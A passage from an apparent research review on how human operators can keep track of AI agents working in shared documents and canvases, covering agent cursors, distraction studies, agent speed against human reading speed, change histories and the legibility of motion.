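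The operator's own task may matter too, though the evidence for this is less consistent. *Moving Icons* (Bartram, Ware and Calvert, 2001), which appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment, describes the movements as slightly but not significantly more distracting to people studying text than to people playing games. The later paper treats the difference as significant, though smaller than the researchers had expected. Writing a headline is closer to studying text than to playing Tetris, so if there is a difference, the movements would distract an operator writing a headline more than they distracted the people playing games.

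All of these are ratings. Bartram and colleagues note that they didn't measure how well people did the main task, so the experiment can't show that a travelling icon makes people read more slowly or play worse. Other studies looked at this and disagree. Bartram and colleagues report that Maglio and Campbell found in 2000 that a continuously scrolling banner interfered with an editing task more than one that scrolled now and then, and that people learned no more from it. McCrickard and Stasko had people browse text while words faded, scrolled or jumped into a second window, and none of the three interfered with the browsing. In *Effects of motion in the far peripheral visual field*, 39 adults took a demanding test with and without movement far out to the side, and the movement had no statistically significant effect on their mental load.

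So people can sometimes work well next to something that moves. The banner result is the most relevant because it compares constant with occasional movement while people edit. Operators might learn about as much from an agent's cursor that moves only when the agent starts or finishes something as from one that never stops, with less distraction. However, none of these signals were related to the main task, whereas an agent's cursor may be about to change the text the operator is writing, which gives the operator another reason to look.

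### A visible agent in a code editor

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested Codellaborator, a code editor in which an AI agent offers help without being asked. The agent ran on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was far less capable than current models.

The agent considered stepping in after events such as the programmer finishing a block of code, running the program, pasting in several lines, writing a comment, selecting some code for 15 seconds or doing nothing for 30. It could then send a message, change the code or leave things alone. If the programmer ignored an offer that followed a pause or a selection, the software waited longer before the next offer.

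In the editor, the agent had a text cursor, which showed where it was editing, and a separate pointer, which showed what it was supposedly attending to. To rewrite a passage, it selected the old code, deleted it and typed the new code, much as a person would. A bubble beside the pointer showed an emoji and a short status such as "Writing code...", and new code kept a purple background for five seconds. Programmers could also open a conversation attached to a line, and the agent placed older messages next to the code they concerned.

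Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs (an event scheduler, a word game and a budget tracker), using a different version of the editor for each. In one version, the agent acted only on request. In another, it changed code on its own initiative but had no visible presence. The full version added the pointer, the text cursor, the status bubble and the local conversations. After each program, the students rated their experience from 1 to 7.

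| | Acts only on request | Acts unasked, unseen | Acts unasked, with cursor and local conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of disruption | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the agent's actions | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Seconds to take in each response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |

The largest difference was between the agent that waited for a request and the two versions that acted unasked, both of which were significantly more disruptive. Awareness was highest with the agent that waited, probably because people can easily keep track of something that moves only when they tell it to.

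The last two columns give the relevant comparison for the cursor. Disruption fell from 4.61 to 3.78, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.131). If the two versions were equally disruptive, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 13 times in 100. Awareness rose from 4.17 to 5.44, but that difference wasn't significant either after correction for multiple comparisons. Pu and colleagues write in their abstract that the added features "alleviated disruptions", and in their introduction they call the improvement significant. The ratings suggest an improvement but don't establish one. With only 18 people, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of this size.

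Even if the result had been significant, it could not have shown that the cursor made the difference, because the full version added the cursor and the local conversations together. Students who felt less disrupted may mainly have liked the tidier conversations. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed a fourth version with the cursor but not the local conversations.

Movement draws attention, but the interviews help explain why a cursor might still reduce disruption. When students couldn't see the agent, it changed the code while they were typing or moving on to the next part. One called the collaboration chaotic because nothing showed which part the agent had modified. A visible cursor gives the operator some warning, so there is more movement on the screen but fewer surprises. Eight students said that the agent's presence made them more aware of what it was doing. Four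 found the presence distracting, and two thought that it took up too much of the screen. The same movement can both inform and distract a person. One of the four who found the presence distracting also praised the cursor for making it clear whose turn it was to write.

Other measures are less favourable to the cursor. The students took about as long to absorb each of the agent's contributions with the cursor as without it. They completed 50 of the 54 programs in the time allowed, and the average completion time, about 17 minutes per program, didn't differ significantly between the versions. But completion time doesn't measure distraction alone, because the agent was also writing some of the code, and the typing time this saved could have offset the time lost to interruptions.

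Timing seems to have mattered a lot. The researchers logged 398 times the agent acted on its own initiative. The students used 212 of these contributions and ignored or missed 138. The other 48 counted as disruptions, in which a student turned to the agent's contribution, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it. Disruptions were most common while students were writing code they had already planned, and rare while they were debugging or tidying up. The agent's rule about pauses worked badly because people who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. An operator who stares at a headline for half a minute is probably thinking hard too, and software would easily mistake this for a good time to attract their attention.

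Some students wanted the agent's visibility to depend on how important its action was. One said a red underline would have been enough for a corrected syntax error. Pu and colleagues recommend this as a general principle, and it fits well with the experiments on moving icons. A cursor that uses the same typing animation for small corrections and major rewrites draws the operator's attention to both, regardless of how much they matter.

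Removing an agent's cursor would not stop the agent from being tiresome if it contributes too often. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that put unrequested suggestions in a chat panel next to the code. The 65 students in the study completed 12 to 18% more tasks with such assistants than with an ordinary chatbot. One version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20, offered up to five at a time instead of three, and had fewer instructions guiding what it suggested. Productivity still rose, but only half as many people preferred this version to the chatbot as preferred the less frequent one.

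### A simulated co-writer

Yin and colleagues come closer to isolating the cursor's effect. All three versions of their text editor offered replacement phrases and comments in the margin. In the first version, the writer pressed a button to get suggestions. In the second, suggestions appeared instantly while the writer was writing. In the third, suggestions also came during the writing, but a cursor moved to the place and typed each one out.

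To make the cursor look human, the researchers first watched eight colleagues act as editors of a prepared essay. Most moved the pointer sentence by sentence as they read, sometimes jumping back or fidgeting. The researchers turned these habits into rules for the software, which picked each movement at random from a set of typical ones, typed at the uneven pace of a fast typist, and kept the gaps between suggestions within fixed limits. They then adjusted the rules until the result seemed human to them.

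The cursor's movements were an animation and didn't show the AI's actual processing. The software sent the text to the language model, GPT-4o, which returned either a finished suggestion or none. If there was a suggestion, the software then animated the cursor delivering it. Between suggestions, the cursor moved slowly along sentences, but the model wasn't processing them at that speed. One writer realised this and remarked that the version without a cursor must also be reading the whole text. Others waited for the cursor to finish "thinking", though its movements didn't indicate whether a suggestion was coming.

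Each of the 48 participants spent up to 25 minutes writing a short opinion piece about smartphones, with 16 people using each version. They then wrote roughly a paragraph with each of the other two versions so that they could compare them in an interview. The questionnaires cover only the opinion piece, while the interviews draw on all three versions.

The cursor mostly helped people know where the agent was. One person said they could see the agent changing one section and carry on writing in another, which is what a situated cursor is meant to allow. Without the cursor, they said, they had to guess where the agent was reading and how long to wait. Some also said the agent felt more like a collaborator, and compared it with a colleague in Google Docs.

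The cursor also interrupted their writing. One writer stopped halfway through a sentence to see what it would do, and another lost their train of thought because it kept moving. This differs somewhat from the distraction in the icon experiments, where a travelling icon attracts the eye for a moment. These writers were waiting for something to happen, and a cursor that keeps moving between suggestions gives them no clear point at which to stop waiting.

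Several participants felt watched or judged. One compared their typing speed unfavourably with the agent's, and another felt that something was chasing their cursor and that they ought to type faster. The agent's cursor would have tended to follow the writer, because the researchers had instructed the model to favour later paragraphs, where the writer was probably working. The agent's comments also contributed to the feeling of being watched. One person became reluctant to write freely because comments arrived before they had finished a thought, and the version without a cursor made such comments too.

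Not everyone minded the agent's cursor. One participant said it had no effect on their own cursor, and another found it jarring at first but soon stopped noticing it. If most people get used to it this quickly, the distraction may only matter for the first ten minutes. But an operator who has learned to ignore the cursor will also miss what it shows. The sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short to see how either effect develops over weeks.

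People rated the agent on two questionnaires. One measured how competent, humanlike and flexible it seemed as a communication partner, and the other covered matters such as trust and engagement. Higher scores are better on both.

| | On request, no cursor | During writing, no cursor | During writing, with cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner questionnaire, total | 76.3 | 64.7 | 77.4 |
| General questionnaire about the agent | −4.4 | −12.1 | 1.9 |

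People gave the lowest ratings to the agent that made suggestions during the writing and had no cursor. When that agent had a cursor, its ratings were about the same as those of the agent that waited for a request. The pattern resembles the one for awareness in the code editor, where the unseen agent also did worst. But the statistical support is thin, since only two of Yin and colleagues' 15 comparisons were significant, both between the two versions without a cursor. Among the comparisons that tested the cursor, the one for the total partner score came closest to significance. Its p-value rounds to 0.05, and the researchers describe it as only approaching significance.

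With the cursor, suggestions also appeared letter by letter. Without it, a highlighted phrase or comment box popped up all at once, which some participants complained about. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the gradual appearance, which would be possible without a cursor.

The researchers didn't measure attention, and they don't report how fast people wrote, how good the essays were, or how often anyone looked at the agent's cursor. Participants said that continuous suggestions made them more efficient, or that the cursor broke their concentration, but nobody checked these claims against what they did. People in Hajizadeh's chart study were poor judges of what had slowed them down, so it would be a mistake to treat these interviews as measurements.

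### Agents that comment and agents that work elsewhere

In both of these experiments, the agent helped with the task the person was doing. In Codellaborator, it reacted to the code the student had just written, pasted or run. In the text editor, it corrected the essay in progress, and the writer had to decide what to do with each suggestion. Looking at the agent was part of the task, since anyone who ignored it completely would have lost its help.

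Several of the problems that writers described should be smaller for the operator with three agents on a web page. The agents are working on the price table, the icons and the phone margins, and none of them is suggesting changes to the headline. An agent that builds a table isn't reading the operator's sentences, so there is less reason to feel judged, and no suggestion is about to interrupt a thought. The cursors also tend to be further away. One participant in the writing study said that in group projects they preferred others to make changes while they were doing something else, and didn't want anyone hovering over the sentence they were typing.

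Other demands on attention could be greater for an operator than for a writer receiving suggestions. A writer who misses a suggestion still has the same essay, but an operator who misses an agent's mistake is responsible for a faulty price table, and so has more reason to keep checking. Each check also takes more attention away from the headline, because the operator has to remember what the agent was supposed to do and judge whether it is doing it. These expectations are inferences. Neither experiment included an agent with a separate assignment, so their disruption and awareness scores shouldn't be treated as estimates for oversight.

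### Waiting for an agent that may need you

Some evidence about separate work comes from people who hand a job to an agent and try to use the time until it finishes. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day. Pu was also the first author of the Codellaborator study. The agents typically worked for between 15 seconds and several minutes, and the interviewees found it very hard to predict how long a job would take.

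Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch mistakes. This sometimes worked, as when one of them saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. More often they found the record of the agent's reasoning hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. One person regularly failed to notice that a job had finished, even while watching for it. Eleven of the 12 also switched to other work during waits, and seven mentioned their phones or social media, which sometimes kept them away longer than they intended.

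Research on interruptions usually assumes that people who leave a task set it aside, do another, and then have to remember where they were when they come back. Pu and colleagues argue that leaving an agent is different because it may finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment, so the person has to monitor both the new task and the agent. One participant described it as "your vigilance is everywhere". The researchers based this idea on participants' accounts and on how often participants left the page. They didn't measure how monitoring both affects people.

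The proposed remedy was Sidecar, a side panel that reads along with the agent. It points out decisions the agent made without instructions and suggests next steps, and the user can discuss these in the panel without affecting the agent. Sixteen people built small web tools or generated short videos, once with Sidecar and once without. The typical wait was a little over a minute in both cases.

People spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs when they had Sidecar, and 35% without it. With Sidecar, the median rating for fragmented attention fell from 6 to 3 on a 7-point scale, but mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking because it was about their own project, but several found it tiring to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. Sidecar showed its suggestions as small lines of text that nobody had to dismiss,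 and it had no pop-ups. Even so, many participants said they paid more attention to its panel than to the agent's code.

Sidecar reduced the double monitoring by keeping people on the agent's task. An operator with other work, such as a headline to finish, can't stay on that task without giving up the independence that the cursor was supposed to protect. The study counts the 35% of waiting time spent elsewhere as lost focus, but people spent some of it checking work messages or answering a manager's questions, which may be an operator's main work.

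A situated cursor could also help with the double monitoring by letting people see the agent from where they are already working. One participant without Sidecar used a phone instead of another tab so that the agent stayed visible on the computer. In a shared canvas, the operator wouldn't need a second device. But an ordinary cursor moves while the agent is working and goes still when the agent has finished, got stuck or stopped to ask a question, which is when the operator should look. Bartram and colleagues' results suggest the reverse, a mark that stays still while the work is going well and begins a small, slow movement in place when the agent needs an answer.

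## When agents act faster than a person can follow

A well-timed signal can get an operator to look at an agent's work, but the change may already be over. An agent that changes forty prices with one command produces no visible movement between the old table and the new one. Even an operator looking straight at the table might notice only that it seems different.

### Commands that leave nothing to watch

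Groupware had this problem long before agents, because a menu command or keyboard shortcut can change a shared workspace faster than other people can follow. Gutwin and Greenberg call such actions "symbolic manipulation", and their remedies add information either before the change or as it takes effect.

The software can show colleagues part of what a person does before making a change. A button lights up on everyone's screen when the person's pointer passes over it, and goes down when they press it. If they open a dialog box to alter an object, colleagues see a small summary of it. This gives colleagues a moment's warning without extra work for the person issuing the command.

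A keyboard command gives no such warning, so colleagues depend on the label, animation or sound that marks the change itself. They have to read a label, and labels for different commands look similar at a glance. They can follow an animation without reading, and they can hear a sound even when the object is off the screen.

Both kinds of remedy need time to work. A person takes a moment to reach a menu, so the software can show colleagues that movement without delaying the action. An agent that acts through commands makes no such movement. The software could run each command as soon as it arrives, so any warning lasts only as long as the software holds the command back. While the deletion label is displayed, the other screens keep the object visible, so colleagues see something that no longer exists. This hardly matters for one deletion, but it would for a hundred in a row.

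### Keeping recent motion on the screen

Another remedy is to leave movement visible after it has happened. In *Traces*, Gutwin (2002) proposed drawing people's recent movements in the workspace, much as a cartoonist draws lines behind a running figure. A computer might send a colleague's pointer position every 20 milliseconds, but on an unreliable network, a delay can make several positions arrive together. The receiving computer then draws them one after another, too fast to see, so the pointer freezes and then jumps. A trace is a line through all the positions, including those the viewer would otherwise have missed.

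Gutwin and Penner, in *Improving Interpretation of Remote Gestures with Telepointer Traces*, tested pointer traces on 24 students. The students watched recordings of a pointer drawing a shape, following a route through numbered circles or looping around a group of circles. They then wrote down the shape, route or group. The researchers delayed a random tenth of the position messages by 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds, or delayed none. Half of the gestures had a trace, a thin line that faded over 800 milliseconds and showed at most about a third of the gesture at any time.

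| Gesture | No delay, no trace | 600 ms delays, no trace | No delay, with trace | 600 ms delays, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 94% correct | 57% | 94% | 93% |
| Route | 85% | 51% | 87% | 85% |
| Group of circles | 88% | 49% | 89% | 93% |

The longest delays reduced accuracy to about half when there was no trace, but the delays had no statistically significant effect on accuracy when there was one. Confidence followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average confidence about shapes fell from 4.6 to 2.5 without the trace and from 4.8 to 4.7 with it.

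Gutwin and Penner compare a pointer without a trace to a film, which becomes hard to follow when frames are missing. A trace adds something more like a drawing, which people can read even when the pointer moves jerkily. The usual fix for jerky movement is buffering, in which the receiving computer collects positions for a while and then plays them back smoothly. Buffering delays all the movement shown, whereas a trace shows the latest position and the recent path together.

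This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The students had nothing else to do, and they knew when each gesture would start because they pressed the space bar to see it. Nobody measured whether the traces would have distracted a person who was writing. The paths of the gestures also conveyed their meaning. Gutwin and Penner expect traces to help much less with pointing, where the location matters.

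An agent's commands are more like pointing. A trace recovers the positions that a delayed pointer passed through. But an agent that edits the footer and then the price table doesn't move through the space between them, so a line connecting the two shows only the order of the edits. That may still be useful, but the line shouldn't look like a path of movement, because the operator might think the agent had inspected everything along it.

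A trace that fades in under a second also helps only an operator who is already looking. An operator working on a headline would need it to last much longer, like the 40-second marks in Hajizadeh's chart experiment. But a fast agent could leave dozens of marks in 40 seconds, and Gutwin and Penner report that people found long or permanent trails distracting.

### How fast agents work

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states that coding agents produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an adult reads about 5.3. The reading figure assumes 238 words of English non-fiction per minute and three quarters of a word per token. By these figures, one agent writes six to nine times as fast as its operator can read.

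The agent figures come from *TraceLab*, in which Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 43 developers using two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, between September 2025 and June 2026. For each call to the model, the researchers divided the number of tokens it produced by the time from the last input to the last output. The median was 46.8 tokens per second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex, though individual calls varied widely.

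The comparison with reading needs two corrections. The token counts include the model's private reasoning, which is encrypted in the logs, so nobody could have read it. It made up about 41% of Codex's output. The speeds also exclude the time agents spend waiting for tools, such as a test run, to finish. The developers' agents produced 187 million tokens in 2,783 hours of responding to requests, or about 19 tokens per second. That is still three and a half times reading speed, so three agents working at once would produce roughly ten times what an operator doing nothing else could read. Most people also read code more slowly than non-fiction.

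An agent's pace is much slower when measured in actions instead of words. The average request in the logs took 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls, or one call every 24 seconds. A tool call is a single command to the agent's software, such as reading a file or running a program. A cursor that moved every 24 seconds would be easy enough to follow. A single agent is hard to follow mostly because each action can be very brief and can change a lot at once. The typical call lasted 0.3 seconds, so an operator who looked up a second later would have missed it, and one call can run a script that alters hundreds of objects.

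*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes experiments with large groups of agents at Cursor, the company behind a widely used AI code editor. In these swarms, some agents divide a goal into pieces and others carry the pieces out. Cursor reports that a swarm that built a web browser peaked at roughly 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) per hour, and that its successor peaks at around 1,000 per second. The company had to write a new version-control system to record commits at the higher rate. Lin writes that code review, stand-up meetings and the other ways engineers coordinate "work at human tempo".

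If a display showed each commit for only 0.8 seconds, it would need more than 13 minutes to show one second of the swarm's work at its peak rate. The swarm doesn't typically work that fast, and a commit is not the same as a visible edit on a canvas.

### One minute of edits

Suppose an agent runs a script on the price table that makes two edits a second for one minute, and the operator needs 0.8 seconds to see each edit. Showing all 120 edits then takes 96 seconds. If the display starts when the agent does and shows every edit in order, it finishes 36 seconds after the agent.

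The delay grows steadily. Each second, the agent makes two edits and the display shows 1.25, so after a minute 45 edits are waiting. If an agent makes *r* edits per second for *T* seconds and the display spends *d* seconds on each edit, the display ends up *T*(*rd* − 1) seconds behind whenever *rd* is greater than 1. Here, the delay after a minute is 60 × (1.6 − 1), or 36 seconds. After an hour at this pace, it would be 36 minutes. Pauses let the display catch up, so a delayed display would easily keep up with an agent that made one small change every 24 seconds.

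Suppose the 60th edit puts the price of the yearly plan in the monthly column, and the edits after it repeat the mistake. The designer can replay the edits with a delay, slow the agent down, merge the edits into fewer marks or show only the agent's finished table. The table below makes the generous assumption that the operator is watching, recognises the mistake as soon as the display has shown it and stops the agent at once.

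| Response | When the display has shown the 60th edit | Edits the operator can still prevent | What stays hidden | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay late | 48 seconds | About 24 | The table's current state | None |
| Slow the agent to the display's pace | 48 seconds | 60 | Nothing | 37.5% |
| Merge into five marks of 24 edits | 36 seconds | 48 | Single edits within each group | None |
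| Show only the result | 60 seconds | None | The order of edits, and anything the agent later reversed | None |

Late replay shows every edit, but by the time the operator sees the mistake, the agent has made about 36 more. The operator is looking at an old version of the table and could easily correct a price that has already changed. The software could instead draw the late marks on the current table, but then some would point to rows that the agent has since moved or deleted. If the operator presses "stop" after the first minute, only the animation stops, because the work is already finished. A replay should therefore show how far behind it is.

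Slowing the agent keeps the display accurate. The software limits it to 1.25 edits a second, so the job takes 96 seconds instead of 60. An operator who reacted before the next edit could stop all 60 that follow the mistake, and perhaps the mistake itself if the software showed each edit before making it. But the typists in the experiment by Ware and colleagues took 2 to 5 seconds on average to respond to a moving signal, and they only had to notice it. The agent makes two to six more edits in that time.

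A slow agent also occupies the operator for longer. An operator trying to write a headline shouldn't have to spend a minute and a half watching 120 small edits, and one who isn't watching gains nothing from the slower pace. The human-paced cursor that Yin and colleagues gave their writing agent was perhaps reasonable for occasional suggestions that a writer had to judge anyway. For Cursor's swarm, a limit of 1.25 commits a second would cut the peak rate by a factor of 800, which would be unacceptable.

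A more sensible version slows only the actions that are hard to reverse. If 119 of the edits run at full speed and the software delays one, say the deletion of the old price list, by ten seconds, the whole job takes about 70 seconds. Speed falls by about 14%, and the operator gets a real chance to prevent the deletion. Someone has to decide beforehand which actions to delay, and a wrong price in an ordinary cell would still be entered without a delay.

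Merging works surprisingly well in this example. Each mark covers 12 seconds of work and might read "24 prices updated". The mark that includes the mistake appears after 36 seconds, earlier than in the late replay, and the operator has only five marks to look at per minute. But the mark would read the same whether the prices were right or wrong. To find the mistake, the operator would have to open the mark and check the prices, or the software would have to point out anything unusual, such as a monthly price that is now ten times the others.

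The software also has to decide which edits belong together. Tam and Greenberg (2006), in *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*, considered grouping changes that are close together in place or time, but warned that this often fails because people mix the steps of several jobs. Grouping an agent's edits is easier in one respect, because the software knows which command or assigned task produced each one. Grouping by task would separate the price changes from a margin the agent adjusted in between. But it can still hide edits that the task didn't call for, which the operator most needs to see.

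Showing only the result disturbs the operator least while the agent is working, but the operator sees the work too late to stop it. Whether that matters depends on how easily the operator can undo the work. A highlighted table at the end of the minute is probably the best of the four for prices in a draft, but it would be the worst if the agent had been sending those prices to customers.

None of these figures comes from an experiment, and the ranking would change with different assumptions. For example, if each merged mark took ten seconds to understand, reading them would take nearly the whole minute. The arithmetic does show that once edits arrive faster than a person can see them, no display can show each one separately, stay up to date and let the agent work at full speed.

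### Coming back after an hour

All four responses assume that the operator is at the screen. An operator who returns from an hour-long meeting can't use a live cursor to see what changed, because it shows only where the agent is now or where it stopped.

How often agents work that long depends on the setting. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. The median response to a user's message took 63 seconds, with about four tool calls, and one in ten took longer than six and a half minutes. One session in ten lasted about three hours or more, but that includes time spent waiting for the user. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, one request in a hundred took more than about 44 minutes. So an hour of unbroken work was rare for a single coding agent in ordinary use. Cursor's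 swarm ran much longer when rebuilding SQLite, a common database program, from the documentation alone. In one configuration, it passed 80% of a set of tests after four hours.

Tam and Greenberg use "change awareness" for people's ability to track what others did to a shared document while they were away. They begin with a case from the Canadian town of Canmore, where an administrative office and a group of developers had exchanged many versions of a plan for a housing estate. One version added a gate across the main entrance. The gate was a small mark on a complicated drawing, among many other changes, and the office approved the plan without noticing it. The mistake came to light only after the developers had built the gate. They weren't hiding it and said they had told a member of staff.

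The case is useful because the approved plan was accurate and complete. An operator who returns to a finished web page is in much the same position as the office. They can see everything the agents did to the page, but nothing marks the one important change among a hundred unimportant ones.

Tam and Greenberg say that people returning to a workspace first want to know whether anything has changed, and should be able to find out with almost no effort. They describe TeamWave Workplace, a program with virtual rooms where colleagues left documents for one another. To find out what was new, users had to log in, go to each room and look around. They visited too rarely and missed changes when they did visit, so they became reluctant to leave anything urgent there. Similarly, an operator who has to open three agents' logs to learn that two of the agents did nothing will probably stop opening the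 logs.

The next questions are those about the past in Gutwin and Greenberg's framework, to which Tam and Greenberg add why someone made a change. People may ask these questions about an object ("what happened to the price table?"), a person ("what has she been doing?") or an area of the workspace. An operator would want to switch between these views, for example sorting changes by agent when one agent has misunderstood its instructions, or by object when two agents have worked on the same table.

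An outcome history shows how a document changed by comparing it before and after, while a process history gives the steps in between. Tam and Greenberg give the example of a newspaper editor who has no time for a reporter's rough drafts and wants only the outcome. Operators are often in the same position. But suppose an agent mistakenly published an unfinished page with the wrong prices and took it down ten minutes later. The outcome history would be empty because the page is the same before and after. Only the process history would show that customers may have seen those prices.

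A full process history soon becomes too long to read. At 19 tokens per second, an agent produces about 50,000 words in an hour, not counting tool output, and those words take three and a half hours to read. The software that Long and colleagues built for people running several coding agents, and tested with 16 developers, therefore keeps records at three levels of detail. These are a complete event log, a mid-length document of decisions, progress and key events, and one-line summaries on a dashboard. The logging program checks for new activity every two seconds and a small language model writes the summaries, so nobody has to interrupt an agent for a recap.

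The summaries also change how a record can explain why something was changed. In 2006, Tam and Greenberg expected people to write down their own reasons because software couldn't work them out, though explaining every small change would take too much effort. A language model can easily attach a reason to each change. But the reason may be wrong, and a one-line summary of the Canmore plan could easily have left out the gate. The operator needs to be able to go from the summary to the change itself. To guard against serious mistakes, the software should also list certain changes, such as deletions and anything visible to customers, even if the model's summary leaves them out.

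A record can also track what the operator has already seen, so that it opens with what is new. Tam and Greenberg suggest recording who has viewed each object, and they treat viewing without objecting as a sign of acceptance. That is often fair between colleagues but would be risky with agents, because an operator who scrolled past 120 new prices on the way to the headline may not have checked any of them. The dashboard by Long and colleagues is stricter. After an agent reports that it has finished, the task stays out of the "Done" column until the developer has verified the result.

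## What an agent's movements reveal about its purpose

An operator can learn what an agent has done from a record, but to prevent a mistake they need some idea of what it will do next. People get much of their sense of what others are about to do from watching them move. When someone reaches for the scissors, an observer can tell well before the hand arrives that they aren't going for the glue on the other side of the table. A colleague's pointer also shows where they are heading on a shared canvas. If it starts drifting from the footer towards your headline, you have perhaps a second to call out that you're still working on it.

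### How early a movement gives away its target

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gives a way to measure how well a robot's movement reveals its goal. It calls a movement legible if an observer can infer the right goal from it quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with handwriting. People write a diary in their usual quick hand, which is predictable, but form their letters more carefully when somebody else has to read them, which makes the writing legible. Similarly, a robot arm that goes straight for one of two neighbouring cups moves predictably, but an observer can't tell at first which cup it is heading for. An arm that first swings away from the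 other cup moves less predictably but makes its target clear sooner.

The calculation assumes that observers expect efficient movement. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses a version in which efficient means short. The steps in that version are as follows.

1. For each possible goal, add the length of the path so far to the shortest remaining route to that goal.
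2. Subtract the shortest route to the goal from the starting point. What remains is the detour that the mover has made if this is the goal.
3. Let each goal's probability shrink exponentially as its detour grows, allow for how likely the goal was at the outset, and scale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a price table is 6 centimetres to the right of a row of icons on a canvas, and both are equally likely targets. A colleague's pointer starts midway between them and 10 centimetres lower down. When it is a quarter of the way along a straight line to the table, the detour is zero for the table and 0.56 centimetres for the icons. The odds are *e* to the power of 0.56, or about 1.75 to 1, so the table is 64% likely. If the pointer instead swings out to a point 2.5 centimetres to the right of its start and 2 centimetres up, the detours are 0.78 and 2.47 centimetres, and the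 table is 84% likely. The second path leaves the pointer slightly farther from the table than the first does, but much farther from the icons.

These percentages depend on the unit of length. In millimetres, even the straight path would make the table more than 99% likely, so somebody has to fit the scale to people's actual guesses. Dragan and Srinivasa describe a key challenge in the related problem of finding out what each observer expects a robot to minimise.

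The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal along the path, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = ∫ *P*(*G* | path up to *t*) · *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *G* is the true goal and *f*(*t*) is the weight at time *t*. A common choice for *f*(*t*) is *T* − *t*, where *T* is the length of the movement. If a movement lasts four seconds and we check it after one, two and three seconds, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. The table below compares two pointer paths with an edit by object identifier, in which an agent's command names the object and nothing moves towards it.

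| | After 1 second (weight 3) | After 2 seconds (weight 2) | After 3 seconds (weight 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | .5 | .6 | .9 | .60 |
| Path that bends away from the other object | .8 | .9 | .95 | .86 |
| Edit by identifier | .5 | .5 | .5 | .50 |

The direct path scores (3 × .5 + 2 × .6 + 1 × .9) ÷ 6, or .60. The edit by identifier scores .50, because the probability stays at .5 until the edit is over, so the operator gets no warning. Even .50 overstates what the edit reveals, since it is the chance of guessing correctly between two objects. On a page with forty equally likely objects, the score would be .025.

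The early weighting suits an observer who watches from the start. An operator who looks up from a headline after three seconds would find the table 90% likely to be the agent's goal with the first path and 95% likely with the second, careful path, which would by then have lost most of its advantage.

Dragan and Srinivasa had novices watch a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a human, and found that legibility and predictability conflicted in practice as well as in theory. Viewers needed some departure from the expected path to recognise the goal early, but too much exaggeration confused them and lowered their confidence in what the robot was doing. The researchers therefore limit how far their method can stray from the expected path.

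An operator who gave an agent its job already knows the broad goal and needs legible motion to learn which cell or heading the agent will change next. But if the agent responsible for the price table moves toward the headline, the movement is informative because it is unexpected. That warning would be harder to notice if every cursor made exaggerated movements for clarity. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) studies people supervising robots and cites evidence that legible motion can draw more informative feedback from them. It describes the effects on the quality of that feedback as largely unexplored.

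### Cursors as by-products and as displays

The reasoning so far relies on movement being consequential communication, which is a fair assumption for a person's pointer. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested whether it also holds for agents. Seven browsing agents and 56 students did three tasks, such as booking a flight, on a website that logged every mouse event. The site recorded a continuous stream of pointer positions from the students, but from the agents it recorded only one position before each click, at the place they clicked.

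*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which work from screenshots, moved the mouse from one click to the next, and that the open-source agent Skyvern moved it much as people do. In the first study, however, Skyvern was among the seven agents whose pointers jumped. The studies may have used different versions of Skyvern or measured movement differently, since a session's total mouse movement doesn't distinguish a glide from a jump. Either way, a designer can't assume that an agent's real pointer follows a path worth watching.

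The cursor an operator sees may have little to do with the real pointer. When OpenAI enabled its Codex app to use a Mac in the background, its designers built a separate system for the visible cursor. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* reports that this cursor wiggles to show that the model is thinking, takes playful paths and matches its colour to the user's wallpaper. *macOS can support two cursors at the same time*, a blog post by Bridge, which has a similar product, calls the second cursor "visual theater". Bridge's software sends a click directly to the target program as two messages, button down and button up, 30 milliseconds apart, so no cursor has to move.

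The wiggle indicates that the model is running. A playful path reflects nothing the model is doing, and by the legibility formula it can do harm, because a curve that happens to bend towards the headline makes the headline look like the target. Yin and colleagues' scripted cursor showed writers where a suggestion was about to appear, but its jitter over a sentence was not evidence that the model was uncertain about that sentence.

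Software that draws a cursor often has the complete command before it draws anything, so it could easily calculate the most legible path to the target. It would be simpler to outline the target immediately. A robot arm's designers need to make its movement informative because the arm has to travel to the cup, but an agent's cursor doesn't have to travel at all. An outline would make the operator almost certain of the target from the first moment, and because it stays in place, it should also distract less than a moving cursor.

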